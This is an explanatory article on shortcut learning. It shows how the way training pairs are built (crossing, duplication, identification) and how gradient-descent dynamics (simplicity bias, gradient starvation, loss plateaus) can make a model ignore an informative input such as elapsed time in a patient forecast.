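# How training pairs can teach a model to ignore an informative input

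## What does it mean for a model to ignore an informative input?

A predictive model ignores an input when changing that input does not change the model's output. This is often correct because the input is irrelevant to the answer, but it is a fault when the right answer depends on the input.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts a patient's state at their next visit from their history (diagnoses, blood tests, drugs) and the number of days until that visit. A doctor enters 2 days, then 730 days for the same patient, and gets exactly the same forecast. The software passes the number to the model correctly, but the forecast does not depend on it.

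The case is invented, but similar models exist. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, trained a neural network on records from a Boston hospital. It takes a patient's history and a requested forecast interval, and outputs probabilities for 64 clinical measurements and 25 types of event. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EHRFlow, which also takes a history and a forecast horizon, measured in days. Neither paper reports that its model ignores the time, but both depend on the model using it. Li and colleagues, for example, query theirs whenever a simulated intensive care unit needs an update.

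The patient's state at the next visit is the *target*, Y. The number of days is the *covariate*, C, the informative input that the model may learn to ignore. The history is the *remaining input*, X, which covers everything else the model receives. A *training pair* joins one set of inputs, X and C, to the correct Y. Hospital records don't come in pairs, so someone has to choose a rule for making them. For EHRFlow, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues start each training window at a randomly sampled visit and end it at the first visit at least M days later, picking M from a fixed set of horizons. The *training distribution* is the probability of each combination of X, C and Y among the resulting pairs. It depends on the rule as well as the patients, so it can differ from what a doctor meets in the clinic.

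Time matters in this example for two reasons. First, diseases progress. *ImageFlowNet* (2024), a model that forecasts medical scans, is based on the observation that a scan 2 years after onset may look very different from one 2 days after, so a single input image has several correct outputs and the problem is ill-posed unless the model is given the elapsed time. Second, the timing of a visit carries information about the patient's health. *Why recommended visit intervals should be extracted when conducting longitudinal analyses* (2024) describes patients whose doctors ask them to return in 12 months. Those who come back after 6 have probably developed unexpected symptoms. A doctor who types "6 months" as a hypothetical question means only that time has passed, not that something went wrong, so even a model that uses the interval may mislead.

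A forecast that ignores how much time has passed can still score well, because many patients change little between visits. *CRONOS* (2025), which forecasts three-dimensional scans at arbitrary times, counts repeating the last scan among its strong baselines. *Patient, Place, Prior (P³)* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about breast MRI. It calls a model "patient-conditioned" if the model simply receives the patient's imaging history. The model makes beneficial use of that history only if its error is lower with the patient's own history than with someone else's. Likewise, a model can receive the number of days without using it, and the average error on ordinary test data is only weak evidence of whether it does.

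### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) stated the problem in general form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they argued that many known failures of neural networks were symptoms of *shortcut learning*. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change. Shortcut learning is the tendency of training to arrive at such rules instead of the one its designers intended.

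Their toy experiment shows how ordinary this is. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the corners. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of that kind can tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have learned this particular shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to position. Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as its training data.

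The data usually contain a *spurious correlation*, an association between an attribute and the target that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, formally defines an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data. By itself, this definition also includes every attribute that a model should rely on. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on whether it holds in other settings, which cannot be determined from the training data.

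Medicine has clear examples of both. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) describe how clinical routine might produce a dataset in which many patients with pacemakers also have heart failure, so that a network can detect the pacemaker instead of using the evidence in the heart itself. In one experiment, they skewed the training X-rays so that heart failure was correlated with being 63 or older, then tested on patients without the skew. Standard training reached an AUROC of 0.66. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A network that first learned its image features from unskewed pneumonia data reached 0.84, although the cohort was small and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. They also warn that some skews are worth learning. Older people get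 more pneumonia nearly everywhere, so a model that reflects this will generalise.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and some use the term for any feature that is easy to disturb. It helps to distinguish a shortcut, which is a property of a learned rule, from a spurious correlation, which is a property of data, because a model may well learn only some of the correlations in its data.

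### Relying on the wrong input and neglecting the right one

Most of the shortcut literature concerns models that rely on misleading information, whereas the hospital model ignores useful information. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) separates these faults by comparing a classifier with an oracle, meaning whoever or whatever gives the correct answer. When an input changes, the classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes but the oracle's does not, and too invariant if the oracle's answer changes but its own does not. The hospital model is too invariant because going from 2 days to 730 changes the correct forecast but not the model's.

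Jacobsen and colleagues showed how far this invariance can go in image recognition. They built a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal variables to an image. Some of those variables determine the class, and the network discards the rest at the final step. They combined the class variables from one image with the discarded variables from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first image across all 1,000 classes. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in a conventional network.

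Following a misleading cue and ignoring a useful input are easy to confuse because the first often produces the second. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal example from robotics, using policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Write T for the task that the instruction specifies, U for the visual information needed to carry it out, Z for an irrelevant visual cue such as the camera angle, and A for the action. The intended policy is π(A | U, T). If each task in the training data has its own camera angle, then Z identifies the task as well as T does, and π(A | U, Z) also fits the demonstrations. This shortcut policy doesn't need the instruction. To expose it, the researchers give the instruction for one task from the camera angle that went with another. The shortcut policy attempts the task that matches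 the angle, so it both follows a misleading cue and ignores a useful instruction.

The training process itself can also lead a model to ignore an informative input. In gradient descent, each example contributes a small correction to the model's weights, and the correction shrinks as the model gets that example right. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that in a simplified class of networks, once the model has learned one strong feature, the examples containing that feature produce too little further correction for it to learn the others. Geirhos and colleagues point to a parallel in animals, the blocking effect. An animal that already associates a flash of light with food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food equally well.

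A model can also neglect an informative input when the input it relies on instead is not misleading. The hospital model may copy the patient's last recorded state, which is relevant and accurate. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports something similar in a path-finding task for language models, where the shortcut uses relevant features in the wrong way. The shortcut absorbs so much of the training signal that the model never learns the main task and fails even on data like its training data. This case does not fit well with the usual definition of a shortcut, under which a model scores well on familiar data.

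### Measuring what an input adds

Whether a model *could* gain from an input is a question about information, and a fair coin is enough to explain the quantities involved.

*Entropy*, H(Y), measures how uncertain Y is before anyone sees it. It averages log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. For a fair coin, both sides have p = ½ and log₂ 2 = 1, so the entropy is 1 bit, the amount of uncertainty one yes-or-no question can resolve. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0.

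*Conditional entropy*, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If Y is the result of a fair coin toss, one full bit remains when X is the date of the toss, and none remains when X is a photograph of the coin after it landed.

*Conditional mutual information* is the further reduction that C brings to somebody who already has X:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

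Let C be a note on which a witness has correctly written "heads" or "tails". The note is worth 1 bit to a person who has only the date but 0 bits to a person who has the photograph, although it is equally accurate in both cases. The value of an input therefore depends on which other inputs come with it. Another input can also increase that value. Suppose we toss the coin twice and let Y be whether the two results match. The second result alone gives no information about Y, because the probability of a match is still 1/2, but it determines Y for somebody who has seen the first result.

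*Log loss* is the usual penalty for a forecast made in probabilities. If the model gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss is log₂(1/q). A forecaster who gives each side of the fair coin ½ has a loss of 1 bit per toss. One who always gives heads 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 when tails does, an average of about 1.74. No forecaster without further information can average less than 1 bit, which is the coin's entropy. Machine-learning researchers usually call the average of this loss over the data cross-entropy, and they often use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. In the hospital example, Li and colleagues sort each continuous measurement into ten bins and train their model on the probability it gives to the correct bin, so log loss applies directly.

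A model's lowest possible average log loss is the conditional entropy of the target given its inputs, so adding C to X lowers that minimum by I(Y; C | X). *LongMoE* (2026), a model for patient records, uses the same quantity to argue that earlier visits help a forecast whenever they contain information that the current visit lacks.

Researchers commonly use two checks, each with limits, to test whether a task or model draws on the covariate. A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained with one input removed, to see how well it can do the task without that input. Geirhos and colleagues mention one that answered questions about a film without access to the film. A *shuffle test* compares a trained model's loss on the true covariates with its loss after the covariates are shuffled across examples. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on their MRI forecaster. They held the target fixed and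 gave the forecaster's learned correction another patient's imaging history, and the error rose. But using the patient's own history was not clearly better than using a population-average correction, because the interval around the difference included zero.

### Two ways to end up with the same blind model

The hospital model could have come to ignore time in two ways. In the first, the covariate adds no information in the training pairs, so I(Y; C | X) is zero in the training distribution, whatever its value in the world. For example, if the hospital books every patient to return after exactly 180 days, the covariate never varies, and a model can ignore it and still reach the lowest possible loss. No training method can learn from those pairs how time affects a patient. Learning that would require different pairs or outside knowledge.

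In the second case, the input is informative, but the model doesn't learn to use it. Return dates vary, and patients who stay away longer change more, but the model can remove most of the loss by copying the last recorded state. Using the number of days would reduce the loss only a little further, and the model learns to do so slowly. This can happen even when the neglected input would be sufficient by itself. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which one reliable feature completely determines the label. Standard training still produced models that depended more on a shortcut than on that feature.

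## When does the way pairs are built make an input uninformative?

Before any training takes place, it is possible to work out how much a model could gain from the covariate in a given set of pairs. Suppose the model gives probability q(y | x, c) to each outcome y, and let p(y | x, c) be the actual frequency of that outcome among training pairs with those inputs. For one combination of x and c, the average log loss has two parts:

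Σ p(y | x, c) log₂ [1 / q(y | x, c)] = H(Y | X = x, C = c) + KL(p ‖ q)

No model can reduce the first part, the conditional entropy. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log₂(p/q), which is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The best model therefore sets q = p, and its average loss is H(Y | X, C). A model that ignores C has to give the same forecast for every c, and by the same argument its best average loss is H(Y | X). So:

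(best loss ignoring C) − (best loss reading C) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C) = I(Y; C | X)

If this is zero, a model can ignore the covariate without increasing its loss. If it is 0.01 bits, using the covariate can reduce the loss by at most 0.01 bits per example.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to measure the benefit of an extra input by conditional mutual information. The paper allows any loss function and requires only that the benefit never increase when the target is re-encoded without losing anything relevant to the extra input. When the target has three or more possible outcomes, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. With two outcomes, many other measures also meet it.

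Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026) derive the identity for robot demonstrations in *From Association to Decision Value*, and note that it leaves out optimisation, learning by finite models, and whether the actions are correct. They studied simulated four-legged robots that had to turn left or right depending on the goal. At each test position, they swapped the goal and checked whether the demonstrator (the controller that generates the training data) changed its first move. If it did, the position scored 1 bit because the move reveals the goal, and otherwise it scored 0. A demonstrator that turns the wrong way for both goals therefore also scores 1 bit. Adding this measure to a forecast of which datasets would train better robots improved the forecast by only 0.059 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with an interval that included zero.

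The identity also compares the best possible predictors, while researchers compare trained ones. Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, write the difference between two trained models as

I(Y; C | X) + (excess loss of the model without C) − (excess loss of the model with C)

where excess loss is how far a model falls short of the best one with the same inputs. A model can therefore do worse with an informative input than without it. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) gives the matching result for single examples: the improvement in log loss from adding an input is an unbiased estimate of its conditional mutual information, provided that the predictors are already optimal.

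Many models predict a number and train on squared error instead. Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, call the corresponding quantity the minimum mean squared error gap. In the notation used here,

E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | X, C])²] = E[Var(E[Y | X, C] | X)]

The right-hand side measures how much the average outcome moves when C varies and X stays the same. It is zero exactly when C never changes that average, even if C changes other aspects of the outcome's distribution. A pairing design can therefore make an input useless under squared error but useful under log loss. For example, suppose a blood measurement stays constant over 2 days, but after 730 days has risen or fallen by one unit with equal probability. Suppose also that half the pairs have each interval, and that the history doesn't help predict which. The expected change is zero at both intervals, so a model trained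 on squared error gains nothing from knowing the interval. A model trained on log loss does gain, because knowing the interval reduces the uncertainty about the change from 1.5 bits to 0.5.

A pairing design can make I(Y; C | X) zero or nearly zero in three main ways, even though the covariate matters in the world.

### Crossing

In *crossing*, whoever builds the pairs combines each (x, y) with every value of the covariate, in the same proportions. Bayes' rule shows the effect:

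p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) × p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

Under crossing, the covariate's frequencies don't depend on y, so the fraction equals 1 and p(y | x, c) = p(y | x).

Suppose a programmer at the hospital wants more training data, so she copies each patient's pair ten times. She gives each copy a different number of days but leaves the recorded state at the next visit unchanged. The number of days now has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but it provides no information about the target. Adding patients or using a larger network would not help.

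Crossing penalises a model for using the covariate. If the model's forecast changes with c, its loss rises by the divergence between p(y | x) and that forecast. Ignoring C is the only optimal behaviour on the combinations in the training set, so a model that started with a sensible response to time would lose it in training.

If the programmer attached long intervals more often to the records of sick patients than to those of healthy patients, the interval would again help to predict the target, but only as a sign of who was sick. A model that used it would still have learned nothing about the passage of time.

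### Duplication

In *duplication*, the remaining input already reveals the covariate. Mutual information is symmetric, so

I(Y; C | X) = H(C | X) − H(C | X, Y) ≤ H(C | X)

The gain from reading C can't exceed the uncertainty about C that remains once X is known. If X determines C, the gain is zero, however strongly the outcome depends on C.

An example with a single noisy bit shows how quickly the gain disappears. Suppose C is a fair bit, the target Y equals C, and X is a copy of C that is correct with probability a. A model that reads C has zero loss. The best model that ignores C assigns probability a to the outcome that X indicates, so its loss is a log₂(1/a) + (1 − a) log₂(1/(1 − a)). The last column gives that model's loss if X becomes a random bit unrelated to C after training.

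| Probability that X matches C | Accuracy without C | Gain from reading C | Loss without C once X is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.08 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | infinite |

As the copy becomes more accurate, the model gains less from using C during training, and a model that ignores C does worse when the copy stops working. At 99% accuracy, one pair in a hundred still shows that C is the better guide, but at 100% no pair does.

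Unlike crossing, duplication allows the model to ignore the covariate but doesn't force it to. When X determines C, the training set never contains the same x with two different values of c, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model would respond if c changed while x stayed the same. A model that uses only C and a model that uses only X both reach the minimum loss. This was the case for the robots whose camera angle identified the task.

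### Identification

The third route, *identification*, depends on the size of the training set. The covariate matters in the population, but X is so distinctive that it identifies one stored record and therefore its target.

Training minimises the loss on a finite list of pairs. If no two pairs have the same x but different targets, then H(Y | X) calculated on the list is zero, and so is I(Y; C | X). A model with enough capacity can reach zero loss by acting as a lookup table from patients to outcomes.

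Even a short history can identify a patient. Suppose each history consists of independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population and none related to the outcome. Among 1,000 patients, about 38% have a unique history with 10 such facts, and 99.9% do with 20. Real histories with dozens of measurements are far more distinctive.

Ordinary testing is more likely to expose this problem than to expose crossing or duplication. A lookup table doesn't work for patients outside the training set, so its loss on new patients is high. But crossing and duplication also affect the test pairs if the same rule produced them, so a model that ignores the covariate will still score very well.

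Identification also makes the value of the covariate hard to measure. If each x occurs once, the data don't show what would have followed the same x with a different c, so any estimate depends on assuming that similar patients are comparable. Serikbayev and colleagues face this problem with robots. Their goal-swapping test requires a demonstrator they can query again, which a fixed dataset with one instruction per state doesn't provide.

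Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a similar problem in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They trained models to match photographs with their captions after adding a meaningless identifier to both. The models mainly learned the identifiers and neglected the content of the scene. This happened both with a small model trained from scratch and with CLIP, a large model already trained extensively on images and text. Two methods for reducing the problem worked only partly. The parallel isn't exact, because the researchers added these identifiers artificially, whereas a patient's history already identifies the patient.

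How well a model can do without an input also depends on what the model can represent. In *Learning the joint distribution of two sequences using little or no paired data*, Mariooryad, Kao and colleagues (2022) consider the extreme case in which there are no pairs, only separate collections of texts and recordings. A flexible enough speech generator can reproduce the distribution of recordings while ignoring the text. They restrict the generator so that each moment of sound depends only on nearby sound and text. It can then produce realistic long-range patterns only by taking them from the text. They used the same principle to break a simple substitution cipher without any paired examples.

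### Keeping the target fixed while the covariate changes

In fixed-target pairing, the same target appears with several values of the covariate. This can make the covariate uninformative, depending on what happens to X.

Imagine a model that uses body weight to decide whether a patient needs a high or low dose of a drug. X is the recorded number and C is its unit, kilograms or pounds. One patient weighs 100 kg (220 lb) and needs the high dose. The other weighs 45 kg (about 100 lb) and needs the low dose. Each patient appears twice in the training set, once in each unit, with the same target both times.

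| What X contains | The four pairs | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| The number, left unchanged when the unit changes | 100 kg → high; 100 lb → high; 45 kg → low; 45 lb → low | 0 bits |
| The number, converted to match the unit | 100 kg → high; 220 lb → high; 45 kg → low; 100 lb → low | 0.5 bits |
| The converted number and the patient's name | Ann, 100 kg → high; Ann, 220 lb → high; Ben, 45 kg → low; Ben, 100 lb → low | 0 bits |

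Changing the unit without converting the number is crossing, and it also makes some pairs false, since a patient who weighs 100 lb should not get the high dose. With conversion, the number 100 occurs with both doses and only the unit tells them apart. The unit therefore gives 1 bit of information about the dose in half of the pairs, or 0.5 bits on average. Each patient's target is still fixed, but the number alone doesn't identify the patient, so the model needs the unit. Adding the patient's name makes the unit uninformative by identification. Ann always gets the high dose and Ben the low one, so the model can ignore both the unit and the number. Checking the pairs for mistakes wouldn't reveal this problem, because every pair is correct.

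A fixed target is therefore not enough to make a design harmful. Whether it does harm also depends on whether x and c change together as they would in the world, and whether anything else in x identifies the record. The same questions arise when one medical history supplies several training pairs with different elapsed times.

### When a model should ignore the covariate

Crossing is also a standard and useful technique. In *data augmentation*, a programmer crops, flips or recolours each training photograph and keeps its label. The crop or the colour is the covariate, and the target stays fixed on purpose, because a recoloured photograph of a horse still shows a horse. (Some augmentations also change the label, to teach the model to respond to the change.) The mathematics is the same as for the programmer who copied patients' records, but she was wrong to treat time as irrelevant.

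*Contrastive learning* applies the idea without labels. It trains an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The encoder gets two versions, or views, of the same image and learns to give them similar representations, while keeping those of different images apart. Only information that the two views share can help with this task.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that two views should share the information the later task needs and as little else as possible. They call this the InfoMin principle. It implies that no choice of views is right for every task. They give the example of a representation that ignores the time of day, which is useless for telling the time.

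They tested this with videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. They constructed the second view so that they could control whether it shared the digit, its position or the background with the first. When the views shared only the digit, a simple classifier using the resulting representation misclassified 16.8% of digits. When they shared only the background, it misclassified 88.6%, which is about as bad as guessing among ten digits. Both results are what we would expect from the information the views shared. But when the views shared both the digit and the background, the error was still 88.2%. The encoder neglected the digit even though it was now useful for matching the views, possibly because the background supplied far more bits. So sharing a factor between views doesn't ensure that the encoder learns it.

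von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a more exact result. They treat an image as a function of two groups of hidden variables: *content*, which augmentation never changes, and *style*, which it may change. The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two views. The first term rewards similar representations, and the entropy term prevents the encoder from giving every image the same one. If every style variable has some chance of changing, and the representation has as many dimensions as there are content variables, then the best encoder keeps all the information about content and depends on nothing else. (The proof also needs technical conditions, such as that the hidden variables can in principle be recovered from the image.) "Content" here means whatever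 the pairs hold constant. It need not be what a person would consider the subject of the picture.

Their experiments with computer-generated objects illustrate the difference. When small random crops were the only augmentation, the background colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the representation, but accuracy on the object's class was 0.14, which is chance for seven classes. Cropping doesn't change colours, so the encoder could match the views by colour alone. After the researchers added colour distortion, class accuracy rose to 1.00 and the background colour became almost unrecoverable. Deliberately training a model to ignore one input can therefore lead it to learn another that it had neglected.

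*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that an encoder that keeps only what two views share will lose any information that appears in only one of them, even if a task needs it. Bleeker and colleagues give an example in which one caption of a photograph mentions "a red car" and another mentions a car "on a street". Both details are true and useful, but neither appears in both captions.

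More recent work suggests that the effects of a pairing rule are hard to predict by considering each factor separately. Dai and colleagues trained a model on pairs of simulated episodes in which a finger pushes an object. The episodes in each pair shared certain physical properties. When they shared the object's mass, a linear readout of the model's representation explained 53% of the variation in mass and 31% of the variation in drag. When they shared both mass and drag, the readout explained 93% of the variation in drag but only 7% of the variation in mass.

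Dai and colleagues explain how this can happen with a model that can store only one property. Suppose mass, drag and stiffness have predictive values of 3, 4 and 2, and a property loses 2 points if it differs within pairs. When pairs share only mass, the net scores are 3, 2 and 0, so the model stores mass. When they also share drag, the scores are 3, 4 and 0, so the model stores drag instead. Someone who checked only that the pairs shared mass would still expect the model to learn mass. The example is linear and the trained networks were not, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that the networks worked this way.

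### Does "shortcut" have a definition without a deployment distribution?

Training pairs alone might show which inputs a model should use. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines one such proposal for language data, by Matt Gardner and colleagues. The proposal counts every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, because context can always change what a word implies.

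Eisenstein tested the proposal on a small artificial grammar that produces restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose three-quarters of the reviews of pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the label. Now suppose that "was" and "wasn't" appear equally often in both positive and negative reviews, and so do "delicious" and "disappointing". Neither choice of word predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Whether a feature affects the label therefore can't always be inferred from whether it predicts the label by itself.

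Conditional mutual information does better on these reviews. Given the rest of the sentence, "pizza" adds 0 bits of information about the verdict, while the choice between "was" and "wasn't" in a review of pizza adds 0.81 bits. (It adds less than 1 bit because the word "pizza" already makes a positive verdict more likely.) But conditional mutual information fails on the noisy bit with a perfect copy, where the target depends entirely on C and the covariate still adds 0 bits. Both quantities describe the distribution that produced the pairs, so neither can show whether a perfect copy in that distribution will remain perfect.

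Causal tests may help, but they require an analyst who already knows what should affect the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the label, and sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features researchers call spurious do affect the label, so training a model to ignore them would be a mistake.

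A causal model can replace a particular deployment distribution, but only by specifying which changes the trained model has to handle, which amounts to naming a family of deployment distributions. The definition that Bleeker and colleagues use similarly depends on the choice of evaluation task. They call a feature a shortcut if it is easily learned and minimises the training objective but may not be sufficient for that task.

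It seems that "shortcut" can be usefully defined only in relation to where the model will be used. In the earlier example, a hospital books every patient to return after exactly 180 days, and a model trained on its records ignores the number of days. As long as the model only forecasts those 180-day visits, ignoring the number is correct and doesn't reduce accuracy. If a second hospital with varying intervals installs the model with the same weights, the model relies on a shortcut there. The training pairs can show that I(Y; C | X) is zero, and often how it became zero, but not which hospital will use the model.

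## Why can training ignore an input that does carry information?

Training may not produce a model that uses the number of days, even if return dates vary in the hospital's records and knowing the number would lower the best possible log loss. Gradient descent starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, without comparing all possible models, so the result depends on which rules the model learns early and how much loss remains after that.

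### A selector that a model ignores for thousands of steps

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task in which the covariate supplies all the missing information and no other input competes with it. The input X is a six-character string with K possible four-character answers, and the covariate C is a two-character selector that picks the correct answer, Y. With K = 20, the string alone leaves 20 equally likely answers, an entropy of log 20, or about 3.0 nats. The selector removes all of that uncertainty, so I(Y; C | X) = log K.

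Sahasrabudhe trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with four layers and about 600,000 weights. Within a few hundred steps, its loss fell to log K and stayed there. The network had learned which K answers belonged to each string and gave them equal probability, which is the best possible forecast without the selector. During this plateau, shuffling the selectors across examples did not change the loss. Much later, the loss dropped to nearly zero. The plateau loss was within a few per cent of log K for every K from 3 to 36.

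K sets the height of the plateau but not its length. In the original design, a larger K also meant more training examples, so Sahasrabudhe ran a control that fixed the number of examples, D, and varied the number of strings instead. With D = 10,000, the wait was about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With D = 20,000, it was about 3,950 steps, again for every K. (The wait ends when the loss falls below half of log K.) The main series of runs, in which each step used 128 examples, gave these results:

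| Training examples (D) | Wait in steps | Approximate passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 450 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1,850 | 24 |
| 20,000 | 3,950 | 25 |
| 36,000 | 8,750 | 31 |

The length of the plateau grew roughly as the dataset size to the power 1.19, so doubling the dataset made the plateau about 2.3 times as long. A training run with a fixed number of steps could therefore end on the plateau just because the dataset was large. Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for why the exponent exceeds 1. In a variant with two selectors and 200,000 examples, the network was still ignoring both selectors after 100,000 steps, although extrapolating the fit would have put the end of the plateau at around 67,000.

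The network learned the strings together rather than one at a time. Halfway through the wait, it didn't reach 80% accuracy on any of 200 sampled strings. By one and a half times the wait, it had reached that level on 99% of them for K = 10 and 87% for K = 20. This suggests that the network learned a general way of reading the selector that worked for all strings. The selector began to affect the output about halfway through the wait, while the loss still looked flat. In the middle of the transition, disabling one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) raised the loss by 1.72 nats for K = 20, more than disabling any other head.

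More noise from the random variation between batches of examples made the plateau last longer. If the plateau were a valley in the loss, that noise should have helped the network escape. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which makes each step larger and noisier, lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. At 0.005 the network never escaped. Sahasrabudhe also measured the curvature of the loss on the plateau and found a saddle, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. For K = 20, the steep upward curve was about 560 times as sharp as the downward one. On this account, a way down always exists, but the slope is so slight that noise along the steep directions hides it. Successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau and in similar directions once the loss fell.

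The explanation fits these measurements, but Sahasrabudhe didn't measure the direction of the noise, which would be a proper test of the explanation. The learning-rate result is also less regular across random starts. With 10,000 examples and three starts per setting, the average wait was 5,950 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, 9,867 at 0.005 and 8,533 at 0.007.

Most of the other results come from a single random start, and where Sahasrabudhe ran three, the standard deviation was 22% to 71% of the average wait. All the main experiments used one size of transformer and one optimiser on artificial strings. Two other kinds of nonlinear network showed the same plateau and drop, but the loss of a two-layer linear network stayed at log K for all 30,000 steps because the network can't combine the string and the selector as the task requires. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes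 similar plateaus in other algorithmic tasks. A small transformer trained to output the sums of a moving window of numbers learned to copy the first element before it learned to add.

### How one feature crowds out another

Most datasets contain a *feature* that is easier for the model to use than the covariate. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied this situation in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using features of controlled difficulty. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to produce models that use the simple features.

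In one dataset, the simple feature separates the two classes with a single threshold but is uninformative in 10% of examples. The other features are complex, because the classes alternate in seven bands, but each of them determines the label completely. Once the simple feature is known, the complex ones still add one bit in a tenth of the cases, or 0.1 bits on average. Networks reached 100% accuracy on new data when trained without the simple feature, but only about 95% when trained with it. A model would also get 95% by using only the simple feature and guessing in the uninformative cases. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help. Accuracy on the training examples was 98% or higher, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the uninformative cases.

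Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always placing zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Networks trained on these images used the digits and ignored the vehicles entirely. However, the vehicles duplicated the information in the digits, so the networks lost nothing by ignoring them.

A calculation with two features shows how the neglect arises when information is available. Let Y be +1 or −1, and let a model give probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) to +1, where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f). The strong feature x₁ equals 10Y in 90% of examples and 0 in the rest. The weak feature x₂ always equals Y. As in the dataset with the bands, the weak feature adds 0.1 bits. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

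dw₁/dt = 0.9 × 10 × σ(−10w₁ − w₂)

dw₂/dt = 0.9 × σ(−10w₁ − w₂) + 0.1 × σ(−w₂)

Each σ term is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Both weights start at zero, so w₂ initially grows at a rate of 0.5. After about 1.1 units of training time, the model gives the right answer a probability of 99% whenever the strong feature is present. By then w₂ is only about 0.1, and its growth rate has fallen to about 0.06, because the 90% of examples that the model already gets right add almost nothing to it. In the other 10%, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 52%. Reaching 99% on those examples takes roughly 1,000 units of training time. It would take about 100 if the strong feature were not in the dataset.

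This tenfold delay is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* later defined it formally. If z_j is the trained model's response to feature j, and s_i is the strength of feature i, then feature i starves feature j when dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0, meaning that strengthening feature i makes the trained model respond less to feature j. The paper proves that this happens with two slightly overlapping features in a very wide network, with a penalty on large weights. It also gives a two-dimensional example with two curved classes. When a straight line can't separate the classes, a network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the classes are shifted slightly so that a straight line can just separate them, the network uses only the horizontal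 coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard penalties didn't change this result.

In the linear calculation, the model eventually learns the weak feature. But the model will permanently ignore it if training stops too soon, if a penalty keeps the weights small, or if the model fits the last tenth of the examples in another way.

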